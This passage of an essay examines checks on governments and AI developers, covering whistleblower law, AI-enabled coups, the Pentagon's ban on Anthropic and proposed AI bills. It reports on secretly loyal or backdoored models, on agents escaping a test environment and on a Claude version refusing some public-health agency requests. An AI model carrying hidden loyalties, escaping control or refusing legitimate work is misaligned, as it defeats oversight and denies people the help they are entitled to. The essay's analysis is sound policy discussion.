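Ordinary civil servants have the best protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers their reports of lawbreaking, abuse of authority and specific dangers. They may even go to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut security on overnight flights. The government dismissed him for breaking a secrecy regulation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an agency cannot remove this protection through its own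 regulations.

People whose job is to find problems may have less whistleblower protection than their colleagues. According to Senator Grassley's office, current case law sets a harder test for officials who make a disclosure as part of their duties, requiring them to prove "actual retaliation". Grassley and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden have proposed a bill that would hold them to the same test as everyone else. This weaker protection matters for AI because the official who tests an agency's system for bias or misuse is the one most likely to notice that somebody has changed it.

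A separate law for federal contractors covers an engineer at the company that built the system. It protects reports to members of Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials, but not to newspapers. Because several AI developers have federal contracts, the law as worded could also protect some of their employees who report a substantial and specific danger, though a court might require a connection with the contract. The Senate took up a bill to expand these protections, according to the Congressional Record.

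If the system belongs to an intelligence agency, the options are much narrower.

| Who discovers the misuse | May they tell the press? | Who decides a retaliation claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Yes, if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids it | An independent board, then the courts |
| Contractor's employee | Not with protection under the contractor law | The agency, after its inspector general investigates, or a court |
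| Intelligence officer or contractor | Not if it is classified | Inspectors general and the agency, with no ordinary lawsuit |

An intelligence officer can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has 7 days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019, an officer used this route to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting head of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed.

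Someone who goes to the press with classified material risks prison, even if the material reveals a crime. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave reporters documents showing that it was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the programme had been illegal. But Snowden still faces charges under the Espionage Act, and American courts do not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public interest. He also handed over many documents about foreign operations, which secrecy laws exist to protect.

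A good channel for secret reports is the main alternative to a leak, and the American one depends heavily on the president. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, and the next month he dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation against civil servants. An officer who finds that a secret AI system is targeting the president's critics may have to report it to someone the president can replace. Currently, before she can contact the congressional intelligence committees, she must notify the head of her agency through the inspector general and follow the agency head's directions on how to contact them. Congress could let her go directly to the committees, where members of both parties would receive the report.

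## Governments that use and control AI

The president who can dismiss an inspector general also directs most of the agencies that would investigate an AI developer. Only a state can subpoena a developer's records, search its offices or force it to switch off a model, so people who want checks on developers usually want the state to have more power over those companies. But the state also buys AI, which lets an army, a police force or a tax office do more with fewer people. Each such gain makes it more important that somebody can restrain the state.

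A government's roles as user and regulator of AI can interfere with each other. A government that can halt a company's models for safety reasons can threaten to do so when the company refuses to help it watch its citizens. A government whose army depends on those models may overlook the company's safety failures. An audit office has less of a conflict because it needs only the accounts from the ministries it audits.

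### One order in two tax offices

In September 1972, John Dean, a White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of about 490 people who had worked for or donated to President Nixon's election opponent. Dean wanted the service to investigate them. Walters told the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and handed it to congressional investigators the next year.

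Even if Walters had agreed, he would have needed many other people. Clerks would have had to find the files, managers to assign the cases, and auditors to open them without being able to say why. Any of them could have asked for the order in writing, worked slowly, resigned or telephoned a reporter. If the order needed 25 people, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 72 per cent (1 − 0.95^25).

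Now suppose that software chooses whom to audit, writes the letters and answers taxpayers' questions. An aide tells an engineer to give more weight to certain political donations, and the letters go out that night. Only two people know, so on the same assumptions the chance of exposure is about 10 per cent. The engineer may not understand what she has done if the aide asks her only to change a number.

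Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls human refusal an implicit guardrail and worries most about losing it in armies. His claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians is too optimistic. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the government imprisoned him and used other commanders. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed partly because its leaders had few other troops they could trust. Refusal restrains a ruler who cannot easily find others to carry out his orders, but automation gives him a substitute that is always available.

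Human refusal can also obstruct just laws. In 2015, after the Supreme Court had recognised same-sex couples' right to marry, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to give them marriage licences that software would have issued.

An automated office can also leave better evidence than a private spoken instruction. Suppose an inspector examines a random 1 per cent of all tax audits. If 490 of all the audits came from the president's list, the chance that she would see at least one of them is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.99^490). But she might not recognise it, because one audit looks much like another, so she would do better to compare how often the software picks each party's donors. This kind of inspection could replace some of the protection that officials used to provide by refusing orders, as long as the president cannot edit the records or dismiss the inspector.

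### Coups with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought apply this reasoning to the seizure of a whole country. They describe three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve him, and the hidden loyalty might spread to later models it helped to build. Or a few people could keep for themselves the systems best at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

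They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders search the models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that several bodies have access to the most powerful systems and that governments prevent any small group from controlling all of the army's AI.

One objection is that nearly everybody, including most of the elite, would lose from such a coup and so would resist it. Hadshar replied in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that events might move faster than institutions can respond. People might not notice what was happening, or a war or mass unemployment might distract them. The plotters could also buy off other wealthy people. Elections might even continue while a small group used AI to choose the candidates and shape the news.

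The last possibility is the most worrying because people often need a visible event before they start resisting. When South Koreans saw soldiers at their parliament in 2024, they knew to resist. A slow change in who selects candidates would provide no such signal, but it would also leave journalists, rivals or courts more time to discover it.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI agents. OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test environment in July 2026, so a general who used AI agents in a coup might find that they pursued goals other than his. That risk could deter a careful plotter but not a reckless one, and the public would hardly be safer if the agents escaped his control.

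The report's conclusions also depend on the forecast that AI will eventually do most or all human work. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would therefore not be very concerned about extreme concentrations of power if AI stopped improving. The tax-office example requires only that one agency automate one task, so the evidence is stronger for guarding against ordinary political abuse now than for any particular estimate of the risk of a coup.

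Hadshar is also cautious about remedies aimed at a single kind of coup. Searching models for loyalty to a company's chief executive, for instance, could make a president more likely to be the one who seizes power. She prefers measures that help against many abuses, such as giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists AI systems as good as the executive branch's. Wider access also carries a risk, because criminals can use good models.

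### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

A real dispute about refusal began when the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its model Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of them undisputed, in detail.

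American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department nevertheless gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

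Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the Defense Department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

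On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, a senior department official, gave the government's written reasons in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had asked for an approval role in operations, criticised the department in the press during negotiations, and questioned the use of Claude in an operation that its contract allowed. He later explained that "approval role" referred to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits.

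The government stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it, and did not rebut the company's evidence that it could not see the department's prompts or switch Claude off. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government's remaining case was about trust. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that an army faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

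Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What the law treats as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation by any person |
| Does a supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation was lawful |

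In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing. She rejected the company's claim about the separation of powers and accepted that the department could choose whose AI to buy.

The appeals court ruled two to one that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating its design, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals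 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The second designation therefore remains in force, and the department can bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied in November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Samuel Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

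The same appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judges know little about running a war, so this caution may be justified. But it means that judicial review of military AI is likely to be weakest in wartime, when the government has the most reason to use the technology.

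CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government also acted against Anthropic in June, forcing it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The power to suspend models goes further than the power to stop buying them, because it can also take them away from other customers. A state needs this power to deal with dangerous models, but could misuse it against a company that had annoyed the president. An independent judge who sees the evidence can help distinguish legitimate use from misuse.

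### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. A defender of intermediate bodies could reply that the company withheld something the state wanted, much as Solidarity's members withheld their labour. Each description fits part of what Anthropic did.

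A company that refuses to sell does little to restrain a government when other companies are willing. If five suppliers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, the government would find a willing one more than 99 per cent of the time. The dispute's main benefit was that the public learned the department wanted no contractual limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance beyond those in existing law. Congress could then decide whether the law was adequate, which is better than leaving the decision to either Hegseth or Anthropic.

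A company's control over its AI after the sale is harder to defend. If officers had to ask a company for an exception during an operation, its executives would be making military decisions, and voters could not remove them for those decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing those terms. Still, a contract that requires case-by-case permission risks creating the problem Hegseth described.

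Refusals trained into a model are harder to judge, because they remain in effect after the sale and users may discover them only when the model refuses a request. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice. A model's refusals can therefore block a public agency's useful work as well as prevent abuse.

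This is a problem for the main remedy in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which relies on models that refuse orders. The appeals court has allowed the department to exclude a supplier for building in restrictions, even if the supplier's motives were good. A supplier whose model refused only plainly illegal orders might avoid exclusion, since the department asked only for lawful uses. But governments rarely describe their own orders as illegal. Suppliers who want military contracts now have a reason to build models that don't refuse in doubtful cases, where a human official might have hesitated.

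A company's refusal would be much more dangerous if it made the only capable model. Having several suppliers protects the government from any one of them, and publishing the limits in advance lets both sides know what they are agreeing to. If a company refuses, the government should be free to buy elsewhere but not to ruin the company, because companies will rarely refuse if doing so threatens their survival. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors went well beyond choosing a different supplier, and Judge Lin found that the law gave him no power to impose it. Companies also need checks, because their executives may misjudge their model or refuse a government simply because they dislike it.

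### The president as the only guardrail

In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*), and added that the United States already had one. His statement applies to AI the old view that a good ruler makes other checks unnecessary.

There are arguments for giving a president this power. A president can act faster than a legislature, and voters know whom to blame. Alexander Hamilton made both points in favor of a single executive in *The Federalist 70*. The June suspension also shows that a president's government can stop a developer without any new law. Someone who fears reckless companies more than reckless presidents might prefer one strong official to a group that acts slowly.

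Trump's remark does not address the insurance argument's first premise, that citizens cannot be sure their rulers are just. Strength and intelligence make a good president more useful, but they also make a bad one more dangerous. A just president can still act only on what he knows, and in May 2026 even OpenAI's engineers did not understand what their agents were doing.

Trump's successor is a greater problem. The constitution prevents Trump from winning another term, so any power he leaves behind in January 2029 will pass to someone his supporters may detest. If 95 per cent of presidents would use AI well, the chance that at least one of the next five would not is 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5).

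The harm could also be large and hard to undo, because AI increases a president's power over the army, the police and the tax service, where abuse does the most lasting damage. A country that dismissed the officials who could have refused orders might find it difficult to restore that check. The strongest point in Trump's view is that badly designed rules could slow American developers and help foreign rivals. But this is a reason to choose checks that impose little burden, such as disclosure, before concluding that one person should replace them all.

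### Making agencies earn deference

American law has recently moved towards stronger presidential control. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) thinks the Court was right that citizens struggle to understand and control expert agencies, but wrong to respond by weakening expertise. Federal agencies report 3,611 uses of AI and classify 445 of them as high-impact.

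Caputo proposes three changes. Each agency would keep a file on every AI system it uses in its decisions, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If a change to a system effectively changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to follow the procedures for changing a rule. Under the third change, which he calls "deference to audit", judges would defer to an agency's AI-assisted decisions only if the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

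In the tax example, the file should show that somebody changed how the software weighs political donations, and a court could refuse to defer to the resulting decisions. An agency that uses one system for a million decisions could reuse much of a single audit, so the audit would cost little per decision.

The proposal depends on who does the auditing. Auditors paid by factories in Gujarat reported pollution just below the legal limit, and a tax agency that audits itself might also find what its head wants it to find. The proposal also requires that people whom the software unfairly picks out learn enough to sue. Deferring to audits therefore works better for benefits, permits and taxes than for secret military or intelligence systems, whose targets rarely discover what happened to them. Congress or an inspector whom the president cannot dismiss would have to see the files on those secret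 systems.

### Laws for an uncooperative executive

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* compares AI law to aircraft, which engineers design to land after losing an engine, and asks how the law could keep working when the executive fails. President Biden's main executive order on AI shows the problem, because it lasted only until the first week of the next administration.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the essay's best example. An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal court. A hostile administration could therefore delay the case, but not indefinitely. It could also rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, but it would then have to put its reasons on record.

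The essay also proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical experts from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Without such experts, legislators depend on lobbyists and the executive to tell them what AI can do. A more ambitious proposal would fund technical help for state attorneys general and base it at the Federal Trade Commission. The *Slaughter* ruling makes the commission a poor place for it, since the case was about the president's power to dismiss one of its members. An office inside Congress, or one the states run jointly, would be safer.

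Spreading authority this way has drawbacks, as the essay acknowledges. Each of the fifty states can make its own mistakes, and a future government will take longer to carry out a good policy. Adding a second check that depends on different people from the first involves a similar trade-off.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill applies only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

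Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of the kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other department or official could suspend a model.

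The requirement to persuade a judge is a safeguard against a president who wants to punish a company. If such a law had been in force in June, the government could have suspended Anthropic's models only by persuading a judge. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the rule, although the rule would also protect every other covered developer.

But under the bill, only one department can take the evaluators' evidence to a judge, and the president can dismiss its head. If he favoured a company or saw no danger, the department could ignore a report of imminent disaster, and nobody else could go to court. Congress could fix this by borrowing from the whistleblower bill and letting the evaluators or a state attorney general go to the judge themselves if the department had not acted within, say, five days.

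The threshold is the same size as the one in California's SB 53, so it probably also misses a series of smaller harms. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but they could still switch to a more lenient evaluator. None of the bill's reported terms limits what the government itself may do with AI.

According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the competing House bill. Lau and colleagues cite a later Politico report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead with a new version without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

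| | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is revising it |
|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | A private draft | A House bill under revision |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides some, including some in California | Overrides only weaker ones |
| Outside review | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | New audit rules for AI systems that help build other AI systems |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, to the Commerce Department | Broader than in the original bill |

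The November elections improved the prospects for stricter rules without making them likely. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can still veto whatever they pass. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Like the whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless it passes first.

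Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signalled plans to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Hearings cannot stop an agency, but Congress could use them to determine whether the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract should become law.

### Whether checks would freeze today's institutions

Making checks hard to remove also risks protecting bad institutions. The American constitution of 1787 had many checks, and for its first twenty years it also barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. In the 1850s, crowds and juries in northern states obstructed a federal law that required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. If machines had enforced that law, fewer people could have obstructed it. Today's liberal democracies probably contain injustices that later generations will find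 as obvious as we find slavery, and powerful AI that defended every current institution could make those injustices permanent.

The usual reply is that good checks keep a society open to change. Free newspapers let critics argue for a better system, elections let them replace the people who run the present one, and courts can stop the government from jailing them. A ruler who abolished these checks to introduce a better constitution would also remove the best means of finding out that he was wrong.

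This reply is convincing for protections of speech and elections but weaker for vetoes. Amending the American constitution requires approval from 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5 per cent of the population, could block a change that everyone else wanted. A society can protect the means of reform without making every reform this difficult. For example, it could let ordinary majorities reorganise agencies and courts' workloads but require wider agreement to postpone an election or close a newspaper.

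Developers face a similar choice when they decide what AI systems should refuse. A model trained to defend the present constitution against all change would prevent improvements as well as coups, while one trained to refuse only attempts to bypass the lawful process would leave reform possible. But the second model might have helped Viktor Orbán, whose party used its large majority to change Hungary's constitution lawfully. Nobody knows how to write an instruction that handles every such case correctly, so people must be able to retrain the model when it proves wrong. For systems that run an army or count votes, retraining should require the consent of more than one body, including some that the president does not control.
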